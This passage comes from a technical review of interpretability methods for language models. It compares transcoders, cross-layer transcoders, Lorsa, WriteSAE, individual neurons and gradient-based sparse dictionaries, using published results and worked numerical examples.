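to the input of feature j in a later one, at the same token and leaving aside the model's rescaling. Here d_i is the direction that feature i writes and e_j is the direction that feature j reads. Only z_i depends on the text. The factor in brackets is fixed, so one can compute it without running the model. The same trick works on the vocabulary. Multiplying e_j by every token's embedding lists the tokens that activate a feature directly, and for one first-layer feature of GPT-2 Small the top of the list was "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

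Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether they could identify features this way without seeing the text. In one blind study, they traced a feature in the ninth layer back to semicolons, opening brackets, surnames and years, and guessed that it responded to semicolons between academic citations. The passages that activated it most did contain such semicolons. They also studied how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year, and found transcoder features that are active for a range of years and raise the probability of later ones.

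The fixed factor can also mislead, because it lists every connection that the directions allow, including ones between features that never occur in the same text. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found that this interference often made the full set of fixed connections harder to interpret than the connections on a single prompt. The fixed connections became readable when limited to features active on a narrow task, two-digit addition.

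### Why comparisons of transcoders and SAEs disagree

A sparse transcoder has a structural handicap. With 32 active features, a small change in its input can move its prediction along at most 32 directions. An MLP with thousands of partly active neurons can respond along many more. Paulo and colleagues therefore added a direct linear path from input to output, which gives a skip transcoder:

m̂ = W_dec TopK(W_enc r_mid + b_enc) + W_skip r_mid + b_dec

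TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The skip matrix W_skip starts at zero and learns the linear part of the MLP's behaviour.

Three groups have compared these methods with SAEs on MLP outputs, and their results conflict. The loss in the table is the model's prediction error after the dictionary replaces one MLP's output. Paulo and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each feature, then had a model use the explanation to judge which passages activate the feature. The table gives the accuracy of those judgements.

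| Comparison | Model | Rise in loss, transcoder vs SAE | Accuracy of explanations, transcoder vs SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunefsky and colleagues, plain | GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B | Equal or lower | – |
| Paulo and colleagues, plain, 32 active features | Pythia-160M | 1.23% vs 1.10% | 78.7% vs 70.2% |
| Paulo and colleagues, plain, 64 active features | Pythia-160M | 1.46% vs 0.79% | 77.5% vs 67.2% |
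| Paulo and colleagues, skip, 32 active features | Pythia-160M | 0.73% vs 1.10% | 80.9% vs 70.2% |
| Paulo and colleagues, skip, 32 active features | Gemma 2 2B | 0.53% vs 1.60% | 79.6% vs 75.8% |
| Lieberum and colleagues, plain | Gemma 2 2B | Higher | – |

Tuning may explain part of the conflict. Dunefsky and colleagues used one learning rate for both methods, chosen by testing only transcoders, and warn that it may not suit SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues trained their transcoders with the recipe for their MLP SAEs, apart from two small changes. In both cases, the training procedure had been designed around the method that performed better. Lieberum and colleagues list other possible causes, including an error in either group's code and a newer activation function that may help SAEs more than transcoders. Another possible cause is the architecture of Gemma 2, whose neurons multiply two values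 computed from the state, unlike GPT-2's.

Paulo and colleagues' results suggest that having a skip path matters more than being a transcoder. Their plain transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs did, as in Gemma Scope. Oddly, the rise was larger when they allowed 64 active features instead of 32, so something other than sparsity probably limited those transcoders. With the skip path, transcoders beat SAEs on every model tested, including two whose neurons multiply readings. The two results on Gemma 2 2B therefore don't contradict each other, since one concerns plain transcoders and the other skip transcoders.

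However, the skip path is a full matrix that is always active, and the count of active features excludes it. An SAE can't use such a path, because an unrestricted linear map from its input to its output would copy the vector perfectly and leave nothing for the features to reconstruct. As with the residualized SAEs described earlier, a linear path can also absorb real computation, which then doesn't appear in any sparse feature. Paulo and colleagues leave the interpretation of the skip matrix to future work, so their lower loss comes partly from a component that nobody has explained.

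The advantage in interpretability may also arise because transcoder features read the MLP's input, which may be easier to describe than the output that features of an MLP-output SAE read. Dunefsky and colleagues allowed for this by comparing a transcoder with an SAE trained on MLP *inputs*. Without knowing which method each feature came from, they found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features, a difference that chance could easily produce. Scores based on explanations may also be a poor way to compare methods. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

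Comparing loss at equal sparsity also somewhat disadvantages transcoders, because their task is harder. An SAE receives the MLP's output as its input and only has to compress it, whereas a transcoder has to predict that output from the MLP's input. A transcoder with slightly higher loss may still be the better choice for explaining why the MLP wrote what it did. The case for transcoders is much weaker when the goal is to describe which directions appear in the output.

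### Cross-layer transcoders and error nodes

MLP dictionaries avoid some duplicates, as Paulo and colleagues argue, but not all. MLPs in successive layers often strengthen a feature that is already in the state, and then each layer's transcoder needs its own copy. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a prompt to name Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, and found a chain of seven steps in which every feature represented Copenhagen.

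Their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) removes such chains. A CLT feature reads the state at one layer and can write to the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer l therefore adds up features from every layer so far:

- z^k = JumpReLU(W_enc^k r^k), the features that read at layer k
- m̂^l = Σ over k ≤ l of W_dec^(k→l) z^k

JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimizes the summed error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. Each feature has a separate decoder direction for each layer it writes to, so training a CLT takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features for an 18-layer model and one with 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The larger CLT averaged 235 active features per token and had a reconstruction error of about 22%.

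Replacing every MLP with CLT features gives a model made of sparse parts, but it often behaves differently from the original. The CLT version of the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. An explanation of the replacement model could therefore describe a different computation from the one the original performs.

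They deal with this by adding corrections for one prompt at a time. At each layer and token position, they add back the difference between the MLP's true output and the CLT's prediction as a constant. They also fix the attention weights and the rescaling factors at their values on that prompt. The corrected model then reproduces the original's output exactly, and each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier parts. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the candidate outputs and the corrections, which are called error nodes. Error nodes have only outgoing arrows, because the graph doesn't explain how the errors arose.

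The corrections guarantee that the graph matches the model exactly on the original prompt, so this match is no evidence that the graph has found the right mechanism. Suppose a transcoder predicts (0, 1.8) for the write (0, 2) in the two-neuron network. The error node supplies the missing (0, 0.2). If we remove the input that drives neuron 1, the real write falls to zero, but the graph still adds (0, 0.2) because the correction is a constant. We should therefore judge the graph by how well it predicts the effects of interventions. Ameisen and colleagues changed features and found that, one layer later, the effects in the corrected model and in the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and larger dictionaries didn't reduce them.

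CLTs can leave out steps that the model uses. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer transcoders show Copenhagen and Denmark features activating each other in turn, while the CLT replaces this exchange with features that each read from one layer and can write to all later ones. If the original model does rely on the exchange, the CLT's shorter graph is easier to read but wrong. However, a per-layer transcoder can miss one link in a long chain, and then nobody can trace the cause further back. Ameisen and colleagues judged the simpler graphs worth the risk and the training compute, though they noted that per-layer transcoders also give useful results.

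### Splitting attention into smaller heads

Attribution graphs show what information attention moved between tokens but not why the heads attended to those tokens, because they treat the attention weights as fixed. Similarly, an SAE on the attention output can identify a feature that several heads wrote together, but each head also has other roles, so the heads' attention patterns do not show which tokens mattered for that feature.

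He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace the whole attention block with thousands of very small heads. Each one reads the state along a single direction w_v and writes along a single direction w_o:

z_i = Σ over j of A_ij (w_v · r_j)

Here A_ij is the small head's own attention from position i to position j. At each position, only the heads with the largest z contribute, each adding z_i w_o to the output. He and colleagues train this low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, to predict the original block's output from its input, as a transcoder does for an MLP. In Llama 3.1 8B, Lorsa replaces a layer's 32 heads with about 32,000, of which 128 are active at any position.

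Because z_i is a sum over earlier tokens, we can see which tokens activated a small head. On the sum "36+62=", three small heads respond to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. In Pythia-160M, another small head predicts a repeated "you", and its computation was split almost equally between two of the original heads.

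About 25% of the small heads corresponded to several original heads in this way. Together with the estimate by Kissane and colleagues, this helps explain why heads make poor units. Most heads have several roles, and a sizeable minority of roles involve several heads, although most roles still seem to belong mainly to one head. By automated scoring, Lorsa's heads were about as interpretable as SAE features. In 24 layer-by-layer comparisons on Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored better in six, worse in three and the same in 15.

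The small heads are only partly separate, though. Performance dropped when He and colleagues simplified how the heads choose where to attend, so in Pythia-160M each group of 64 shares one set of attention weights. Each group is nearly an ordinary head whose output dimensions can switch off individually. More than half of the small heads were never active, and early attempts to find small heads that work together across layers failed. Lorsa's reconstruction errors also correlated with those of SAEs on the same layer, which suggests both methods miss some of the same structure.

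### When the write is a matrix

Some language models replace part of their attention with recurrent layers, which store past information in a matrix of fixed size instead of looking back at every earlier token. In the simplest form, each token adds a product of two vectors, k vᵀ, to the memory S. The key k acts as an address and v is the content. With k = (1, 0) and v = (3, 5), a later token that reads the memory with the query (1, 0) retrieves (3, 5), and one that uses (0, 1) retrieves nothing. Gated DeltaNet, a common design, also fades old content and partly erases what was stored under a similar key:

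S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

The last term is the write. An SAE for the residual stream has vectors in its dictionary, and a vector cannot replace the write. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, therefore trained SAEs whose dictionary entries, called atoms, are products of two vectors, like the write. This also reduces the number of parameters. In the model Young studied, an atom has 256, while an unrestricted matrix of the same size has 16,384.

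Because an atom has the same shape as a layer's write, it can replace one directly. At positions where an atom was active, Young replaced the model's own write with the atom, at the strength given by the SAE, and let the model continue. Young compared this with deleting the write and with inserting a random atom of the same strength, measuring how far each moved the final output probabilities. Across 4,851 positions in three layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the learned atom changed the probabilities less than deletion did 92.4% of the time. Random atoms generally did worse than deletion, so the direction of the learned atom matters.

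Doing better than deletion is a modest standard, however. In layer 9, the median KL divergence was 0.40 with the atom and 1.09 with the write deleted. In layers 1 and 17, the median was about 2 even with the atom, which is a large change in the model's predictions. Young also found that deleting the writes wherever any of a large group of layer 9 atoms was active raised the prediction error by only 0.005 bits per token, which is hard to reconcile with these values.

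It is also unclear whether the matrix-shaped dictionary is responsible for WriteSAE's results. Young also trained an ordinary SAE on the flattened memory and reduced each of the SAE's entries to the nearest product of two vectors. In the main layer and head tested, this baseline beat deletion at 91.4% of positions, compared with 91.3% for WriteSAE. The matrix shape did help on Mamba-2, a different recurrent model, where WriteSAE beat deletion at 82.9% of positions and the baseline at 76.3%. On RWKV-7, a third design, both methods were near chance.

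The same recipe also failed on a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, where atoms beat deletion at only 48% of 600 positions, even though the SAE's reconstruction error was lower than on the small model. Young trains WriteSAE to rebuild the accumulated memory, not the individual writes, and suspects that as models grow, an SAE that does the first well is less likely to do the second well. Young proposes training on the writes directly.

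## The case for using the network's own neurons

An MLP already consists of parts, its neurons, so a researcher can decompose it without training a transcoder to learn new parts that imitate it. The neurons' contributions sum exactly to the MLP's output, so using all of them leaves no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues point out that following a learned dictionary through a model's training takes extra compute, whereas the neurons are available at every stage.

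Neurons have a further advantage because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. In the two-neuron network from the background, the neurons receive 1 and −0.5, and ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. If we instead rotate this pair of inputs by 45 degrees, apply ReLU, and rotate back, we get a different result. The rotated values are about 1.06 and 0.35. Both are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them, and rotating back gives 1 and −0.5. The new state is then (0.5, 2.5) instead of (1, 2.5). So unlike rotating the axes of the residual stream, rotating the axes on which the nonlinearity acts changes the network. Arora and colleagues suspect that this is why they needed so many fewer parts when they used MLP activations instead of MLP outputs.

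The argument applies only to MLPs. Inside an attention head, one can rotate the values the head copies and adjust W_O to compensate, so those values have no privileged basis. Even in an MLP, a privileged basis doesn't help much if nobody can tell what the neurons do.

### Why researchers left neurons

In 2023, most interpretability researchers thought that nobody could understand a network by reading its individual neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, citing a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For the same paper, a rater scored the neurons of a small language model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, as Nick Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Also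 in 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

Superposition seemed to explain these results, and it implied that researchers had to train a dictionary before they could study a network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) list two more reasons for moving away from neurons: representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons.

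### A different reading of the old evidence

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce the original evidence and argues that researchers misread it. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as the network storing the car feature in a combination of neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron does this, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing coverage by MIT Technology Review, adds that Cammarata attributes the cat-and-car neuron's responses to a V shape common to cats and cars.

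Cammarata blames weak tools and ordinary architectural faults for what remains hard to interpret in InceptionV1. In models with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Versions with less capacity had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated concepts. This is evidence against superposition in one family of image models, but language models have to store far more facts and may still use it.

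For language models, the main evidence in the essay is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining variety to growth during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

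It is hard to decide what counts as one job. Someone who sees only the finished neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, while someone who looks hard enough can probably find a link between almost any two things. Cammarata says the percentages depend on this choice and on how weak an activation one is willing to count. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The 90% is therefore a rough estimate by a researcher with a strong view.

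According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, because researchers can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how thousands of them together produce an answer.

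### Testing what neurons do

A description that predicts a neuron's behaviour is better evidence than a judgement that its activations look related. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a judge model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, because a rough idea of the topic may be enough. In a harder test, they removed a neuron's strong activations and replaced them with values simulated from the description. The replacement undid 73% of the damage that they estimated it could undo. A model could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

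Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but argue that the activations that matter most are also the easiest to describe. They study a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the selected experts to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%.

Other models need more of their neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous author inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest. Even if every neuron had a perfect description, someone explaining a single token in a large model would have to read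 thousands of descriptions.

Shone and Dunlap examine what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in the 28th layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the model names the author of the fourth Gospel and when it names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. A list of the neuron's inputs would look like a mixture of unrelated topics, even though its output has a simple meaning, and an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention "John".

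In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were distributed across neurons, since making the model get one wrong usually required changing many of them, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. These results are better evidence against the objection that neurons are unreadable than against the objection that there are too many of them.

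### Making neurons comparable with transcoder features

The most detailed comparison with learned features comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. A fair comparison needs some preparation, since a transcoder has a few dozen active features per token and nearly all neurons have some activation. Neurons in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models also multiply two readings of the state x:

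- g = w_gate · x
- u = w_up · x
- a = σ(g) · u

The function σ is close to zero for very negative g and close to g itself for large positive g. Strong activations therefore usually have a positive g and can have either sign, depending on u. In that range, a ≈ g · u, and the direction in which the activation changes fastest is

∇a ≈ u w_gate + g w_up

If g and u are both 3, the activation is about 9 and this direction is that of w_up + w_gate. If g is 3 and u is −3, the activation is about −9 and the direction is that of w_up − w_gate. Each neuron responds to two different patterns, and its outputs for them point in opposite directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two features, one for each sign of the activation.

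They then keep the k strongest activations at each token, with k between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero. A fixed threshold would not work in every layer because activations in Qwen 3 grow about tenfold from early to late layers.

Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons per layer, so pruning with a k of 64 keeps 0.6% of them, far below the shares that inneratom-ai found necessary. Without further changes, this pruning gives a high KL divergence, and on Gemma 3 4B its reconstruction error is larger than that from always predicting the average output. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found that neurons did worse than transcoders on both measures.

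Shabalin and Piotrowski fix much of this with a learned linear correction. If y is the output of the pruned MLP, the corrected output is

ŷ = W y + b

W starts as the identity matrix, and training adjusts it to reduce both the reconstruction error and the KL divergence. Because the correction is linear, each neuron still writes along one fixed direction, though this direction differs slightly from the one in the original model.

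With the correction, neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders across models, but their reconstruction error was still higher. Adding a linear path from the layer's input reduced the neurons' reconstruction error but not their KL divergence. According to the paper's main text, such additions close part of the reconstruction gap, but according to its appendix, transcoders reconstruct less accurately than neurons once the path is added. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

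That conclusion is plausible, but the neurons had an advantage in training. Their correction was partly tuned on KL divergence, the measure on which the neurons then did better, and the paper describes no such tuning for the transcoders. The correction also removes two advantages of neurons, because it needs training and leaves an error. Still, the result shows that a few dozen neurons per token carry most of the information the next layers use, as long as a linear map compensates for the thousands left out.

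### Copies of neurons inside transcoders

Transcoders also learn many of the original neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 (depending on the analysis) with those of the same neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder with 256,000 features had a close match for 93% of the neurons. Neuron features are more selective than the neurons they match and typically activate about a third as often.

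The table uses the 0.7 threshold and gives averages over the layers in each half of the model.

| Model | Share of active features, first half | Share of active features, second half | Share of dictionary, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 27% | 48% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 53% | 7.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12% | 43% | 10.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% | 17.7% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% | 3.8% |
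| Qwen 3 14B | 46% | 55% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% | 31.1% |

Neuron features are a small part of most dictionaries but activate much more often than other features. In the second half of the model, they made up more than half of the active features in seven of the 13 transcoders. In Gemma 3, their share of the dictionary grows with model size. Their share of the active features doesn't grow steadily overall, but it does two-thirds of the way through the model, where it rises from 57.9% in the 1B model to 82.8% in the 27B model with the 0.6 threshold. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the growth in dictionary share to larger models having more neurons while the dictionary size stays the same. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 27B model has only about three times as many neurons per layer as the 1B model, while the dictionary share grew almost fivefold.

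Some neuron features clearly affect the model's performance. Earlier work had linked addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Removing the contributions of the matching transcoder features cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

A feature that reflects something in the model should reappear when one retrains the transcoder from a different random start. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and looked for features with a close match in the other transcoder. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared, and 78% of those were neuron features. Making the dictionary 32 times as large, with a million features, raised the number that reappeared only to 22,000, of which 48% were neuron features.

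These transcoders kept the k largest activations. The result was quite different with JumpReLU, the thresholded function that Gemma Scope 2 also uses. About 67,000 of 262,000 features reappeared, but only 13,000 features in the whole dictionary were neuron features, so at least four-fifths of the stable features matched no neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these features, which are a serious exception to the paper's claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP.

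A third comparison asks whether a transcoder responds to changes in its input as the MLP does. At a given token, the MLP's Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. In the two-neuron network with neuron 2 off, its only nonzero entry is 2, because a small rise in the first coordinate makes the MLP add twice as much to the second. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active features:

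J = Σ d_f e_fᵀ

Here e_f is the direction that feature f reads and d_f is the direction it writes. In the 22nd layer of Gemma 3 4B, this matrix had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's Jacobian. The neuron features alone also gave about 0.3, and the other features alone gave about 0.05. Across six Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, the strongest neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the full transcoder in late layers.

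Comparing Jacobians favors neurons, because the MLP's Jacobian is itself a sum with one term per neuron. The comparison also tests only small changes, and a feature could still predict what happens when a large intervention pushes many neurons across their thresholds. But a similarity of 0.3 is low for a model of the MLP's computation. A transcoder can predict the output well on ordinary text and still predict poorly how the output would change if the input changed slightly.

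### Weak activations, early layers and specific phrases

Neurons compare less well with transcoder features outside their strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a judge model ten passages that activate one feature and ten that activate another, then asked it to match one more passage to one of the two. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the passages came from the top of each feature's range. When the passages came from across the whole range, both scores fell, but those for neurons fell noticeably more. A neuron's weaker activations seem to form several clusters with different meanings, so a description based on its strongest activations may be wrong about most of the text that activates it.

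The case for using neurons is also weaker in early layers. Neuron features are usually rarer there, and they made up at most a third of the early-layer nodes in circuits. This may be because early neurons are more polysemantic, so a transcoder gains less by copying them.

Neurons fail most clearly on two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each of 1,500 phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski searched the first six layers for the single neuron or transcoder feature that best detected it. They then checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that most strongly activated that unit. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons.

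Standard probing tests, which measure how well a few units predict a label, would not have shown this. On 113 such tasks, neurons did as well as transcoders or better in every model. Neurons also averaged 0.988 on the two-word phrases, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But a neuron can be more active on "social security" than on similar text without the phrase and still be far more active on something else. Probing scores are therefore weak evidence that a unit represents a concept, whichever method scores higher.

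The transcoders' lead on phrases depends heavily on how they are trained. On Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary transcoder matched only 2.6% of the phrases, while one whose training also required smaller parts of the dictionary to work alone matched 21.7%. The number of neurons may also matter, since the expert neurons in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, matched 20.1% without any dictionary.

In later layers, a transcoder can sometimes separate meanings that individual neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in the 22nd layer are active, but none is specific to "red". The transcoder has features specific to "red", each combining two to four neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence of real polysemanticity but are unsure whether the model uses "red" or two-word phrases as units.

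## The case for decomposing gradients and contributions

A neuron or a dictionary feature can be very active without affecting the output. Suppose two units in a layer have activations h₁ = 10 and h₂ = 1, and the rest of the network computes

y = ReLU(h₁ − 20) + 3h₂

The output is 3. Setting h₁ to zero leaves it at 3, while setting h₂ to zero lowers it to 0. Training an SAE on these activations would favor h₁ instead, because leaving out h₁ would add 100 to the squared error and leaving out h₂ would add only 1. The gradients rank the two activations correctly, since ∂y/∂h₁ is 0 and ∂y/∂h₂ is 3.

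An activation shows that something is present, and a gradient shows whether a small change in that activation would affect the output. Anyone who wants to explain or change a model's answer needs to know that effect. Researchers have used gradients to improve dictionaries for activations, and some go further and decompose the contributions themselves, or the gradients of the output with respect to the weights.

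### From gradients to contributions

Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives contributions of 0 and 3 in this example, which match the effects of removing the units. The match fails if the gradient changes as the activation goes from zero to its current value. If h₁ were 30, its gradient would be 1 and its contribution 30, although removing it would lower y by only 10.

The estimate can also be too low when a function saturates, meaning that its output stops changing as its input grows. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the estimated contribution of x is zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

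Their solution, Integrated Gradients, takes the average gradient over a straight path that starts at a baseline x′ and ends at x. It then multiplies this average by Δ_i, the distance that input i moves along the path:

IG_i = Δ_i · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + αΔ)/∂x_i dα, where Δ = x − x′

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the saturated example is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the contribution is 2 · ½ = 1. For h₁ = 30, the gradient is 1 only on the last third, which gives the correct contribution of 10. The contributions always add up to the difference between the outputs at x and at the baseline, a property called completeness.

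Completeness doesn't settle how to share credit between inputs that act together. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs can be switched from their baseline to their actual values, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". Removing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0. These two effects sum to 2, so no complete method can match both, because its credits must sum to 1. Several proofs identify Integrated Gradients as the only method with certain desirable properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

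Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to hidden units in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. They move the input from the baseline to its actual value in ten steps. At each step they multiply the change in a unit's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that unit, and they add up the results. If the gradient is constant across the steps, the total reduces to activation times gradient. Researchers also use such scores to pick the members of circuits, which is separate from the decompositions below.

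### Training dictionaries on effects

The most direct way to make a dictionary reflect effects on the model's output is to train it to preserve that output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) replaced a state with the SAE's output and ran the rest of the model. They trained the SAE to minimize the usual sparsity penalty plus the KL divergence between the model's original and new outputs, without requiring it to reconstruct the state. The table compares three SAEs for the residual stream before layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, chosen to have similar effects on the model's prediction error.

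| What the SAE is trained to match | Active features per token | Live features | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state itself | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and all later states | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed about two and a half times as many active features as the one trained only on the output. With the same number of active features, both end-to-end SAEs raised the cross-entropy by less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. So ordinary SAEs use much of their capacity for details that hardly affect the predictions.

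Matching the output alone does not determine the features, though. SAEs trained that way from different random starts learned quite different features, and the states in later layers were far from the original ones. The model was reaching the same answer through different intermediate computations, so these features may not describe how it normally works. Training the SAE to match the later states as well mostly fixed both problems, which makes the last row of the table the more convincing result. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as for ordinary SAEs.

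In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) kept reconstruction error as the training loss and used gradients only to choose which features may be active. They first tested how well the size of a random change to an activation vector predicts the change in the model's loss. Size was a poor predictor because changes of the same size could differ in effect by up to three orders of magnitude, depending on their direction. The gradient was a better predictor, especially for small changes and in later layers.

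Their gradient SAE keeps the k features with the highest scores,

score_i = z_i + β z_i · |d_i · ∇L|

where z_i is a feature's value before selection, d_i is its dictionary direction and ∇L is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the activation vector. They set β to 100,000 because the gradients are tiny. A feature with a value of 5 and a slope of 0.00001 along its direction scores 10, while one with a value of 1 and a slope of 0.001 scores 101. The weaker feature wins because it matters more to the loss.

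Olmo and colleagues added feature directions to GPT-2 Small's state and measured the change in probability of the tokens each direction most strongly promotes through the model's final matrix. On average, gradient SAE features raised these probabilities more than five times as much as features from SAEs that select by activation alone, and they raised other tokens' probabilities less. The strongest features of the two methods were about equally strong, but the averages differed because the gradient SAE had fewer features with no effect on their tokens. This test favours features that act directly on the output tokens, so a feature that works by activating something in a later layer would score badly.

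A gradient SAE is also an awkward description of what the model represents. The loss compares the prediction with the token that came next, so which features are active depends on text the model hasn't processed yet.

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, avoid this by using the output only in training, and for most layers only indirectly. For each layer they train an encoder, which turns the state entering the layer into sparse features, and a decoder, which predicts the state leaving it. Training has two phases:

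- With 64 active features, each layer learns to predict the next state. The last layer learns to reproduce the model's output probabilities.
- With 32 active features, the layers train again, one at a time, from last to first. The last layer again matches the output. Each earlier layer learns to predict the next state in such a way that the next layer's encoder, now frozen, produces the same sparse features from the prediction as from the real state.

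A feature in an early layer therefore survives if it helps predict the surviving features in the next layer, and so on up to the output. Across eight models with up to about 2 billion parameters, replacing one state with its prediction gave an average KL divergence of 0.048, compared with 0.052 for end-to-end SAEs. Removing the most active features changed the output more (0.216 against 0.185). On GPT-2 Large, training took 3.2 hours, compared with 8.4 for end-to-end SAEs and 2.1 for ordinary ones.

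Oddly, end-to-end SAEs do worse on KL divergence, which they are trained to minimize. This might be partly because the new method went through the training data twice and the others only once. But the sparse target clearly helps. When Kaneko and colleagues ran the same two phases on GPT-2 Large but kept predicting the full next state in the second, the KL divergence was 0.068 instead of 0.046.

They also compared how well the methods steer a model's sentiment and truthfulness. To make the comparison fair, they set the strength of every intervention to change the output probabilities by the same average amount, 0.05 nats of KL divergence per token. Sparse-to-sparse features had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, steering raised GPT-2 Large's accuracy by about 50 percentage points. The steering directions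 came from labelled answers to other questions in the same test, so they may partly reflect how the test's correct and incorrect answers are written.

### Decomposing contributions

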